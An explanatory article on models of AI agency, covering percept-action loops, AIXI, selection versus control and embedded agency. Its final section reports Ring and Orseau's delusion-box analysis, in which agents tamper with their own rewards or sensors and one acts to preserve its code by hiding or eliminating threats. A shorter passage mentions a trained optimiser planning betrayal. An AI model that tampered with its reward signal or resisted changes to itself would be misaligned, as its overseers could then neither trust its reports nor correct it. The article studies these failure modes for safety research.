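# Active and passive problem-solvers: percepts, actions and final goals as a model of AI agency

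## Problem-solvers and agents: the basic distinction

In artificial intelligence, a *passive problem-solver* is a system that takes in a fixed problem, computes an answer, returns it and stops. It works with the information that came with the problem and the computing resources it was assigned. An *agent*, or *active problem-solver*, interacts continually with its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. It receives information, acts, and then receives more information, some of it resulting from its own actions. Unlike a passive problem-solver, an agent can therefore act to change the information and resources it has while it is still working.

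A route planner and a driverless taxi deal with the same task in these two ways. The route planner receives a starting point, a destination and a map with expected travel times. It searches for the quickest route, displays it and stops. Unlike many navigation apps, this planner does not recalculate as the car moves. If a lorry overturns on the bridge a minute later, the displayed route becomes a bad one, but the planner correctly solved the problem it received. The taxi has to get the passenger to the destination. When it reaches the lorry, it brakes and turns into a side street, and what its cameras show next depends on which street it chose. If the battery runs low on the detour, the taxi can stop at a charging point. The taxi may well contain a route planner, which it runs again whenever the road ahead changes, so a passive problem-solver can be one component of an agent.

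### Percepts, actions, policies and goals

Most of the vocabulary for describing agents is standard in AI textbooks. Russell and Norvig explain it in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, using an automated taxi as one of their worked examples.

The *environment* is everything that receives a system's actions and produces its percepts. For the taxi, this means roads, traffic, pedestrians, potholes and the passenger. A *sensor* is a channel that carries information from the environment to the system, such as a camera or a speedometer. A *percept* is what comes in through the sensors at one step, such as a set of camera images and the current speed. An *action* is what the system emits at one step, such as a touch on the brake. An *effector* (Russell and Norvig write "actuator") is any channel through which actions reach the environment. The taxi's effectors include its brakes,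 steering, horn and display screen. The percept stream is the sequence of percepts, the action stream is the sequence of actions, and the *history* at any moment is the record of both so far.

Agents and their environments don't have to be physical. A software agent's percepts can be keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and its actions can be writing a file or sending a packet. Russell and Norvig argue that whether an environment is real or artificial matters less than how complicated the relation is between what the agent does, what it perceives and what counts as success. Their example of an easy physical environment is a conveyor belt, where an inspection robot always has the same lighting, sees only familiar kinds of parts and can only accept or reject them. A software agent that scans internet news for its users and sells advertising alongside has a much harder environment.

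A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. In a small example from the same chapter, a vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares and perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. This policy could be written as a table with a row for each possible sequence of percepts, but the table would be infinite unless somebody limited the length of the sequences. Russell and Norvig therefore distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping that depends on the percepts alone, from the agent program, the code that produces the behaviour on a real machine. A policy in this sense describes a system from outside, so the taxi's policy has an entry for "lorry across the bridge, side street free" whether or not any engineer thought of that case.

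A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Someone who takes on extra shifts to pay for a flight to see her sister has the visit as a final goal and the wages as an instrumental one. For the taxi, getting the passenger safely to the destination is the final goal, while reaching the motorway and charging the battery are instrumental. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses the terms "end goals" and "instrumental sub-goals" for much the same distinction. It adds that in present AI systems people mostly set the end goal, as when a passenger names a destination, and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. The taxi is useful because the passenger doesn't have to specify every turn.

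### Transformational and reactive systems

One source of the contrast between answering and interacting is the software engineering of the 1980s. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls noticing it while consulting one day a week for Israel Aircraft Industries, where engineers were designing the electronics of a fighter aircraft. The engineers could give him the precise algorithm that measured the distance to a target. When he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, they had to look up the answer in a two-volume specification. When he asked whether that answer still held with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, they found a clause in the other volume that gave a different response. By the fifth or sixth such question the engineers had to call the Air Force, and by the eighth or ninth the Air Force had no answer either.

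The effect of pressing a button in flight depends on the aircraft's mode, and so on what has happened before. Harel and his colleague Amir Pnueli came to call systems dominated by this kind of behaviour *reactive*. *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985) is an early paper of theirs on the subject. The opposite term is *transformational*, for systems that mainly take an input and produce an output, as in measuring a distance. Ngo (2016), in *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, illustrates the difference with a compiler, which turns a program's source text into output and terminates, and an operating system, which communicates with its environment the whole time it runs.

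Two papers from 1990 state the difference more exactly. *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990) holds that a description of a reactive system must specify how inputs and outputs relate over time, not just which output follows from which set of inputs. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) define a reactive system as one whose main role is to maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment, rather than to produce a final result on termination. The distinction does not depend on how often a system runs. *Reactive animation*, a later article from the Weizmann Institute, where Harel and Pnueli both worked, counts a system as transformational even if it does its prescribed work repeatedly, once for each new set of inputs. A route planner that answers a million queries a day is therefore still transformational, while the taxi is reactive even on its first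 trip.

The distinction affects how one checks that a system works. To check the route planner, one looks only at its route, but to check the taxi, one has to look at the whole drive. Manna and Pnueli therefore express requirements on reactive systems as properties of entire sequences of states, and they discuss Leslie Lamport's earlier division between safety and liveness properties. A safety property is that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property is that some good thing eventually happens. ("Safety" here is a technical term, much narrower than in "AI safety".) The taxi must never hit a pedestrian, and it must eventually deliver its passenger. Both requirements are needed, since a taxi that never left the depot would satisfy the first. Manna and Pnueli give a similar example, in which two processes must never be in a protected part of their code at the same time. A useless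 program can satisfy this requirement by never letting any process in. For a program that should return an answer, the matching liveness requirement is that it finishes. A system that may run for ever can have many more, such as that a certain event keeps recurring without end.

### Does interaction add computing power?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Wegner drew a much stronger conclusion from the contrast, arguing that interaction goes beyond what any algorithm can do. His target was the Turing machine, the model of computation that Alan Turing published in 1936, in which a device with a finite set of rules reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any effective procedure can compute. *Are there new models of computation* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) rejects the later form of Wegner's argument. It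 reports his claim that a Turing machine must have all its input on the tape before it starts, whereas an "interaction machine" exchanges input and output with its environment as it runs, and can handle a potentially infinite stream of input. The premise is plausible enough, since a taxi's input includes traffic conditions that aren't available when it sets off.

The conclusion met early objections. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, pointed out that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, which makes it doubtful that he had refuted anything the classical thesis claims. Cockshott and Michaelson give a more concrete reply. Suppose people teach a computer with a simple learning program by typing, while a device records every keystroke on paper tape. If the tape is given to a second, identical computer with the same program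 at the end of the first one's working life, the second will pass through the same states and produce the same outputs, although all of its input was on the tape before it started. They also show how to build a machine that keeps its memory between tasks, which is the standard model of an interaction machine, by replacing each halt instruction in an ordinary Turing machine with an instruction to return to the starting state and read more input. The resulting machine is still a Turing machine, although it never stops.

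Aaronson's *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* argues that a Turing machine can interact if it is connected to a communication device, just as it can run a toaster's logic if it is connected to a toaster. Nobody ever claimed that it could do such things without the right equipment. Aaronson parodies the idea that interaction requires a new model of computation by noting that, since a Turing machine cannot toast bread, one could also announce a revolutionary model with toasting as a basic operation.

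The critics are right about computability. If no algorithm computes a function, attaching a keyboard to the computer will not change that, unless the answers themselves come in through the keyboard. But the replay argument leaves out how the tape was made. The second computer can work from a tape only because the first one was connected to the world. The tape contains what people typed in response to the first computer's outputs, so different outputs would have led to a different tape.

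Cockshott and Michaelson concede that outside input makes another kind of difference. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a startup program of 2^19 bits (about 524,000) that reads no input. However long it runs, the total information on the disk and in its output cannot exceed the size of the program by more than one bit. Information here means the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the data. Once the computer reads from a keyboard or a communications line, this limit no longer applies. To the extent that Wegner's distinction amounts to this, they allow that it has "some practical validity". An agent's exchange with its environment therefore gives it information that it could not have derived from what it already had, though not the ability to compute the uncomputable. The agent with the old map, for example, could not have found out about the lorry on the bridge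 by further computing.

### Interaction without goals, and goals without interaction

Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. This definition covers both the taxi and a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and turns a heater on or off. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth accept the thermostat as an agent outright. They write that it has embedded preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, even though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences.

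The words "can be viewed as" make the definition even broader. Russell and Norvig grant that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but say this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They intend the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. That is reasonable for a textbook, but it leaves the definition too broad to determine which systems call for special care.

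Chai and Railton respond to the same difficulty by treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about available behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, while a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has several to a modest degree. Systems that recognise handwritten digits or predict the structure of proteins usually do not count as agents, because they only predict and classify.

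The two properties that matter most here are interaction and goal pursuit. The word "agent" tends to blur the distinction between them, but a system can have either without the other. Interaction is a continuing exchange in which a system's outputs can affect its later inputs. A system pursues a goal when it selects what it does by how well it serves some end.

| | No goal pursuit | Goal pursuit |
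|---|---|---|
| **No interaction** | A pocket calculator applies fixed rules to the keys pressed and displays the result. | A route planner searches for the route with the shortest travel time, displays it and stops. |
| **Interaction** | An operating system responds to clicks, files and signals for as long as it runs, without steering towards any particular outcome. | A driverless taxi perceives and acts again and again until the passenger has arrived. |

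The top row holds passive problem-solvers. The route planner belongs on the right of this row because its search has a goal, although that goal is a feature of its answer (a short travel time on the map) and not an event on the road. The bottom row holds reactive systems. Manna and Pnueli's definition covers both the operating system and the taxi because it concerns only interaction. If we accept Poole and Mackworth's reading of the thermostat, it belongs in the same cell as the taxi, though its policy is much simpler.

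The line between the columns depends partly on the observer. One could say, for example, that the operating system has the goal of keeping its programs running. Poole and Mackworth say that treating something as goal-directed is a modelling assumption, which may or may not suit the application. It makes sense to model a drug-sniffing dog as having purposes, while another dog may be modelled as just part of the environment. The line between the rows is easier to check, because one can inspect the connections. The AI agents that now attract attention belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Chai and Railton describe them as systems that act to change the world, have goals that guide their decisions, and form and evaluate plans to reach those goals.

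Safety researchers care about the distinction because an agent can change what information and resources it has, so limits on its knowledge or computing power at the start of a task may not last. People choose the route planner's map and memory in advance, and someone can check the route before anyone drives it. The taxi can find out what is round the corner by going there, and it can get more energy by driving to a charger. A software agent with a network connection may be able to look up a document that its user never supplied, or obtain more computing power than it started with. Chai and Railton trace the distinctive risk of agency to the feature that makes it useful: people specify an end and some constraints, and the system finds the means, sometimes having to act before anyone could approve the step, as when a car has to avoid a collision. A long-running debate about "tool AI" concerns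 whether systems deliberately kept passive could provide most of the benefit.

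## The loop between percepts and actions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a standard mathematical model of the exchange between an agent and its environment. The exchange proceeds in turns. In each turn the agent emits one action and the environment returns one percept. If aₖ stands for the action in turn k and eₖ for the percept that follows it, the history after two turns is a₁e₁a₂e₂. The third turn then goes like this:

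1. The agent's policy, written π, gives a probability for each possible action in the light of the history a₁e₁a₂e₂. One of these actions, a₃, occurs.
2. The environment, written ν, gives a probability for each possible percept in the light of the history and a₃. One of these percepts, e₃, reaches the agent.
3. The history grows to a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃e₃, and the fourth turn begins.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation and lets both π and ν depend on the whole history, not just the latest percept. A taxi may need to remember a diversion sign from three streets back, and a pedestrian may react differently to the second blast of the horn than to the first. In this model, each percept also contains a *reward*, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to maximise its total reward.

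The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For three turns,

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃e₃) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · π(a₃ | a₁e₁a₂e₂) · ν(e₃ | a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a taxi comes to a fork and always takes the road to the bridge. With probability 0.4 it finds a lorry across the bridge. It then always turns into a side street, which is clear with probability 0.9. The history "bridge road, lorry, side street, clear" has probability 1 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the taxi tossed a coin at the fork, π(a₁) would be 0.5 and the product would fall to 0.18.

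People who build an agent can change the π factors, while the world determines the ν factors. But every ν factor is conditioned on the agent's earlier actions, so changing the policy changes which percepts are likely.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the loop as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't read. This much of the model is symmetrical, so one could swap the labels "agent" and "environment". In Hutter's account, the reward breaks the symmetry, because the agent has to learn from the environment but the environment doesn't have to learn from the agent.

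### AIXI, an ideal agent for an unknown environment

If the agent knows ν, a short formula gives its best action. Let V(h) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from history h until its last turn. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ r(e) + V(hae) ]

where r(e) is the reward in percept e, hae is the history h with one more turn added, and V is zero after the last turn. For each action, the formula averages over the percepts that might follow, counting both the immediate reward and the best that can come afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides, the calculation unfolds turn by turn into an alternation: maximise over actions, average over percepts, maximise again, and so on to the end.

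Suppose the taxi at the fork can take the ring road, which is worth 7 points, or the bridge road. At the bridge, crossing is worth 10 points if the way is clear and nothing if a lorry blocks it, while the side street is worth 6 points on average. The calculation starts at the bridge and works back to the fork. If the taxi sees that the bridge is clear, its best action is to cross, which is worth 10. If it sees a lorry, its best action is to take the side street, which is worth 6. The bridge is clear with probability 0.6, so the bridge road is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 points, more than the ring road's 7.

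Real agents rarely know ν. Hutter first published AIXI in 2000 as a model of what an agent should do if it knows only that some computer program could simulate its environment. AIXI replaces ν with a weighted mixture of all such programs, written ξ. A program that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. AIXI then maximises and averages exactly as before.

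The agent learns because the weights change with the history. Suppose a mixture contains two environments with equal weights. A lorry blocks the bridge with probability 0.1 in one and 0.7 in the other, so the mixture predicts a lorry with probability 0.4. If the taxi finds a lorry, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to a lorry, then divides by 0.4. The weights become 0.125 and 0.875, and the predicted probability of a lorry on the next trip rises to 0.625. The programs in AIXI's mixture are deterministic, so the update either keeps a program or removes it entirely. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this as eliminating programs once they conflict with the history.

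*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of universal intelligence, which is expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Many agents can do better than AIXI in a particular environment, but Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

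Hutter could not show that AIXI always ends up doing as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, because no agent can. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, only one of which leads to any reward, and each door locks permanently behind it. If the agent picks the wrong door, it may learn everything about its mistake but can't correct it. A system that only watches doesn't have this problem, because it takes no actions that could cut it off from later rewards.

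The model also needs a horizon, the number of turns over which the agent adds up rewards. Hutter gives an example in which any run of √l days of work earns l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100. An agent that lives forever, and always does what would be best for an unlimited lifetime, keeps postponing its holiday because working longer always earns more holiday per day of work, so it never receives any reward.

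No computer can run AIXI. The mixture includes every program, and some programs run for ever without producing their next percept. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can tell all of these from programs that are merely slow, so we can never be sure that a calculation has added up the right weights. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program gives better and better provisional answers for it, even if nobody can tell at any given moment how close the current answer is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, contrary to Hutter's 2012 article.

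Leike and Hutter found two obstacles. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and it can be impossible to find out whether they do, even though either action would be equally good. Second, the original formula for an unlimited horizon counted only futures in which the interaction never stops. They avoided both obstacles by using the recursive formula for value and accepting an agent that is slightly less than optimal, which makes the agent limit computable. Hutter had earlier proposed a version that can run on a computer, which considers only programs up to length l and allows each of them time t. Its computing time grows as t · 2^l, so with programs of up to 100 bits it needs about 10^30 times t.

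### Prediction and one-shot problems as special cases

A passive predictor is an agent whose actions make no difference to what happens next. In the product for a history, the ν factors then don't depend on the actions, so ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) has the same value whatever a₁ and a₂ were. For example, tomorrow's weather will be the same whatever a forecaster says today.

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed from the 1960s on, is the ideal form of such prediction. It uses the same kind of mixture as AIXI, but its programs output a sequence without taking actions as input. Hutter fits prediction into the loop by treating each action as a guess at the next bit of a sequence and giving a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess affects the reward but not the sequence, and the agent can always work out the true bit from its guess and the reward.

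A predictor gains nothing by looking ahead when its guesses don't affect its later rewards. It gets the highest total reward by going for the highest reward each turn. A chess player who cared only about the next reward would play badly, because the reward comes at the end of the game and depends on all the moves before it. The predictor also doesn't have to choose between exploring and using what it already knows, because it receives the same information whatever it guesses.

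The two theories match exactly if the agent knows the probabilities of the sequence. For the universal mixtures, Hutter could only argue that the match should hold approximately. Suppose the shortest program for a sequence is 20 bits long. Solomonoff's method makes at most about 28 errors on it, because each error removes half of the remaining weight. For AIXI as a predictor, Hutter could prove only a limit proportional to 2^20, or about a million, because his proof guarantees only that each error removes one program. He believed that a much better limit exists, but wrote that he had "only weak arguments" for it.

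A one-shot problem involves a single action, so the history is a₁e₁ and the alternation reduces to one maximisation and one average. The route planner's problem is one-shot if it knows the map and the travel times at the start. Hutter discusses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. A version of his agent that knows the distances outputs the shortest trip at once, since it has nothing to learn by acting. The only difficulty is computing time, which the model ignores. In Hutter's view, unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has yet stated precisely what problem a driver has to solve.

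### Plans and policies

A system can take many actions and still make little use of the loop. AI textbooks describe a "simple problem-solving agent" that receives a percept, updates its description of the world, formulates a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that would reach it. It then carries out the actions one at a time. Meanwhile, it keeps receiving percepts and updating its description, but it doesn't use the description to choose an action until the sequence has run out. This is *open-loop* behaviour. In *closed-loop* behaviour, the agent chooses each action based on all the percepts so far.

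An open-loop agent follows a *plan*, a fixed list of actions, whereas a closed-loop agent follows a policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might be in. As the number of steps increases, the number of possible policies grows much faster than the number of possible plans. Take an agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts that acts three times. A plan consists of three actions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. A policy has to cover one situation before the first action, two before the second (one for each percept the agent may have received), and four before the third. That makes seven situations with two possible actions each, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies.

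| Actions in a row | Plans | Situations in which the agent decides | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2^1,023, a number with 308 digits |

This count covers deterministic policies and leaves the agent's past actions out of its situations. Hutter notes that this loses no information, because the policy already determines what the agent did after each series of percepts. In the three-step case, a table that also listed different past actions would have 21 rows instead of seven, and there would be about two million ways to fill it in. Most of these tables would differ only in rows that never come up.

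Each of the 8 plans is also one of the 128 policies, one that gives the same actions whatever the agent perceives. The best policy is therefore never worse than the best plan, and it is often better, as in the taxi example. If the taxi has to fix its whole journey at the fork, "bridge road, then bridge" is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and "bridge road, then side street" is also worth 6. The ring road is worth 7, so the best plan is to take it. The best policy is worth 8.4 and starts with the bridge road instead, because the taxi will be able to look before it crosses.

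A plan works as well as a policy in a deterministic, fully known environment, because the agent can work out in advance everything it will see. A driverless taxi can also avoid storing a policy for every situation by rerunning its route planner whenever the road ahead changes.

### Selection and control

A route planner may examine thousands of routes before displaying one, and a taxi may make thousands of small steering movements. Both could be called optimisers, but Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word covers two kinds of process. His example of *selection* is simulated annealing, an algorithm that starts with a candidate solution, tries random changes to it and gradually settles on a good one. A selector can produce any candidate and get a score for it. Its earlier attempts don't affect how good a later candidate is, and only the final output counts.

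His example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and effectors but only one flight, so it can't try many paths and keep the best. Each movement of its fins affects both how the flight ends and which paths remain open. It is also harder to measure how well a controller optimises. With a selector, one can compare the output with the other candidates in its search space. With the missile, one has to compare the actual flight with flights that never happened, and it isn't obvious which ones to include.

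A chess program combines selection and control. It is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take moves back, but it uses selection to choose each move, searching through many possible continuations. Demski writes that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. AIXI has the same structure. Each turn, it works through all possible futures, but only one action reaches the environment. The search can be no better than the model it runs on, while the agent's success depends on what actually happens.

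Nesting can also go the other way. Engineers often find a good controller by selection, for instance by training a neural network in a physics simulation before it steers a real robot. A clever search also behaves a little like a controller if each test takes a long time, since it can't recover the time it spent on a poor candidate.

Demski was replying to an essay on systems that become optimisers through training, which defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally. That definition excludes many controllers. He lists cases ranging from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and suggests that things start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program. This matters for safety because a system without internal search might still steer powerfully towards a bad outcome. Demski expects that such a system would not explicitly plan a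 betrayal, behaving well until it is strong enough to stop, but he adds that nobody understands trained optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

Demski isn't satisfied with any way of separating selection from control. Selectors usually get better feedback than controllers, but many search algorithms use only rough scores, and one can imagine a thermostat with a perfect thermometer. Another possible distinction is that a controller's choices change its later options, but this fails for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, yet Demski counts this as control because the gambler really wins or loses money on every try. He prefers to say that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. But natural selection doesn't fit this either,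 since its trials are living animals. He ends by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says that he is still "somewhat confused".

The slot machine example suggests that the useful question for safety is whether trying an option has consequences. A route planner can consider driving into the river a thousand times without harm, but a taxi causes harm if it tries this even once.

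### Searching a map and searching the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth proposes a related distinction based on where the options are. Someone might search a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. If she compares each rock on a balance with the reference weight and the best rock so far, keeping the winner, she is searching in the territory. If she instead weighs every rock on a scale, enters the weights in a spreadsheet, runs the same comparisons there and then goes back for the right rock, she is searching in the map. Both searches use the same algorithm.

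A map takes effort to make, but one can make it before knowing what it is for and then use it many times. A street map is worth making for a city full of drivers, though not for a single journey. Wentworth thinks systems with an internal map may look more like agents because their knowledge carries over to new tasks. Searching in the territory avoids errors in the map. The scale may drift, or someone may mix up the rocks after weighing them, whereas a search with the balance only requires the balance to work correctly. For the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong.

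Wentworth believes that people who contrast selection with control usually have the distinction between map and territory in mind, since possibilities that never happened exist only in a model. Evolution is an exception, because Demski treats it as selection although it takes place in the territory.

One reader objected that a map is a physical thing too, so the two searches differ only in where the information is stored. Another noted that whoever makes the map has to guess what will matter, since a spreadsheet of weights doesn't help find the most beautiful rock. A third cited a missile that flies by satellite navigation until it nears its target, then switches to its own sensors. These objections blur the distinction without making it useless, because an agent carrying out an open-loop plan depends entirely on the map, while an agent in a closed loop can correct the map by observing the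 territory.

### Where the boundary between agent and environment fails

The model assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Actions go out through one channel, percepts come in through another, and nothing else crosses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change, as every real agent is.

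Unlike Alexei, an embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, can think about and improve herself, and consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. For example, a software agent that can write to the disk where its own program is stored may change the rule by which it chooses later actions. The environment then returns more than percepts, and a π that stays fixed while the agent acts no longer describes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept this criticism of AIXI, whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite.

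*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a small machine that runs inside its environment, and shows that the size of the machine's internal state limits its memory and computing capacity. Such an agent can benefit from acquiring more computing power. AIXI can't, because the dualistic model gives it unlimited computation, so the model misses one of the main reasons an agent might seek resources. AIXI also can't include itself in its model of the world. Its mixture contains only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable, so it never considers a world that contains a second AIXI.

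Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes unclear. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To predict what would happen if it took the five, it divides the probability of "takes the five and gets a certain result" by the probability of "takes the five". Both are zero, so the division is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that reasons by logical proof and takes the five because it proves that taking the ten would bring nothing. That statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, since in logic a false assumption implies anything.

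Several researchers have tried to repair AIXI. The most direct way is to treat actions like percepts and use one universal mixture to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter tested this on a simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action. An imagined adversary chooses these sequences, and no program could generate them, so the agent might never produce them. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that widens the mixture until it includes worlds with agents of the same kind, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

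Meulemans and colleagues go furthest in removing the boundary. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its environment, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It can therefore take into account that an identical copy of itself will probably do whatever it does. But when the agent has to choose an action, they replace its predictions about its own actions with a policy to be optimised. The probability of a history is then again a product of policy factors and environment factors, which restores the boundary in the agent's decision-making.

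## Final goals: what they refer to and how to detect them

AIXI maximises a reward that it receives with its percepts, whereas a driverless taxi's goal, the passenger's arrival, is an event in the world. The taxi's cameras and door sensors can only give it evidence that this event has happened.

What counts as success depends on what the final goal refers to. If the taxi's goal is to maximise a number that arrives by radio after each trip, interfering with the radio can be as effective as driving well, but that interference achieves nothing if the goal is for the passenger to arrive.

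### Rewards, percepts, the world and answers

A final goal can refer to a reward signal, the percept history, the state of the world as the agent models it, or the correctness of an answer.

| What the goal refers to | Example | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A reward signal among the percepts | Maximise the score that the taxi company sends after each trip | Anything that raises the score, including tampering with the receiver |
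| The percept history | Receive camera images of the passenger getting out at the station | Anything that produces those images, including a photograph held in front of the camera |
| The state of the world, as the agent models it | The passenger is at the station | Driving the passenger there, and keeping the sensors accurate enough to tell |
| The correctness of an answer | Output the quickest route on a given map | Computing longer or better |

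Researchers usually write a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible history a number, higher for better histories. For a reward goal, the function depends only on the reward in the latest percept. For a percept goal, it can depend on all the percepts so far. For a goal about the world, the agent also has to infer the state of the world, because the history doesn't contain it.

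Unless the problem is fixed in advance, a goal of answering correctly favours some outcomes outside the computation over others. The shortest route on a given map, for example, is fixed, and driving does not change it. But if the goal is for a forecast to come true, a system with suitable effectors could succeed either by forecasting well or by bringing about whatever it forecast.

### The delusion box

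Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own percepts. They begin with a more familiar problem, in which engineers reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, but it soon learns that driving in circles earns the most reward. An intelligent agent in the real world will probably have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors, so it might find an easier way to get a high score than any its designers had in mind.

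To model this, Ring and Orseau put a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action, such as a turn of the wheel, with a small program for the box. The box runs this program on each percept from the environment and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves every percept unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any time. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all built like AIXI and differing only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future. They assumed that each agent had already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

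A *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises the reward in its percepts, which is at most 1 per turn. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 every time. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per turn, even if the agent gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p · r + (1 − p), even if the agent gets the full reward whenever there is no box. The box is therefore better once

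p > p · r + (1 − p), which means p > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent earns an average of 0.5 honestly, it will use the box by the time p reaches two thirds. If it earns an average of 0.9 honestly, the threshold is about 0.91. Doing well at the intended task therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, since more exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

A *goal-seeking agent* has to receive a certain series of percepts once, and its score halves with every turn it takes. Suppose two percepts are enough to meet the goal, but getting them honestly takes 12 turns. The honest route scores 2^(−12), while faking the percepts has an expected score of p · 2^(−2), where p is the probability that faking works. Faking is better when p exceeds 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

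A *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point each time it predicts its next percept correctly. It programs the delusion box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau use the fact that the number of errors a universal predictor makes depends on how improbable the truth initially was. If environments with a delusion box had a combined weight of 2^(−10), and the true environment in all its detail had a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent would need about 10 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn to predict the world. Hutter's passive predictor also maximises correct predictions, but it has no box, so it can only get more points by predicting better.

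A *knowledge-seeking agent* maximises what it will have learned by some later date. Specifically, it seeks a history that its initial beliefs made as improbable as possible, because such a history rules out the most environments. It can learn little from the output of its own program, so the optimal version of this agent will not keep using the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate random percepts. Pure noise is also hard to predict, so a box that produced it could apparently satisfy the agent.

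The reinforcement-learning agent can still observe the world while using the box, because it only has to replace the reward and can leave the rest of each percept unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what their sensors deliver, so they can no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent with a delusion box is not necessarily harmless, even though it has everything it was after. They considered an environment that can read and change the agent's own code. In a simplified case, the only program that could replace the agent's code is one that makes the box report no reward. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code, because its reward is already at the maximum and only replacing its code could lower it. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first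 look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

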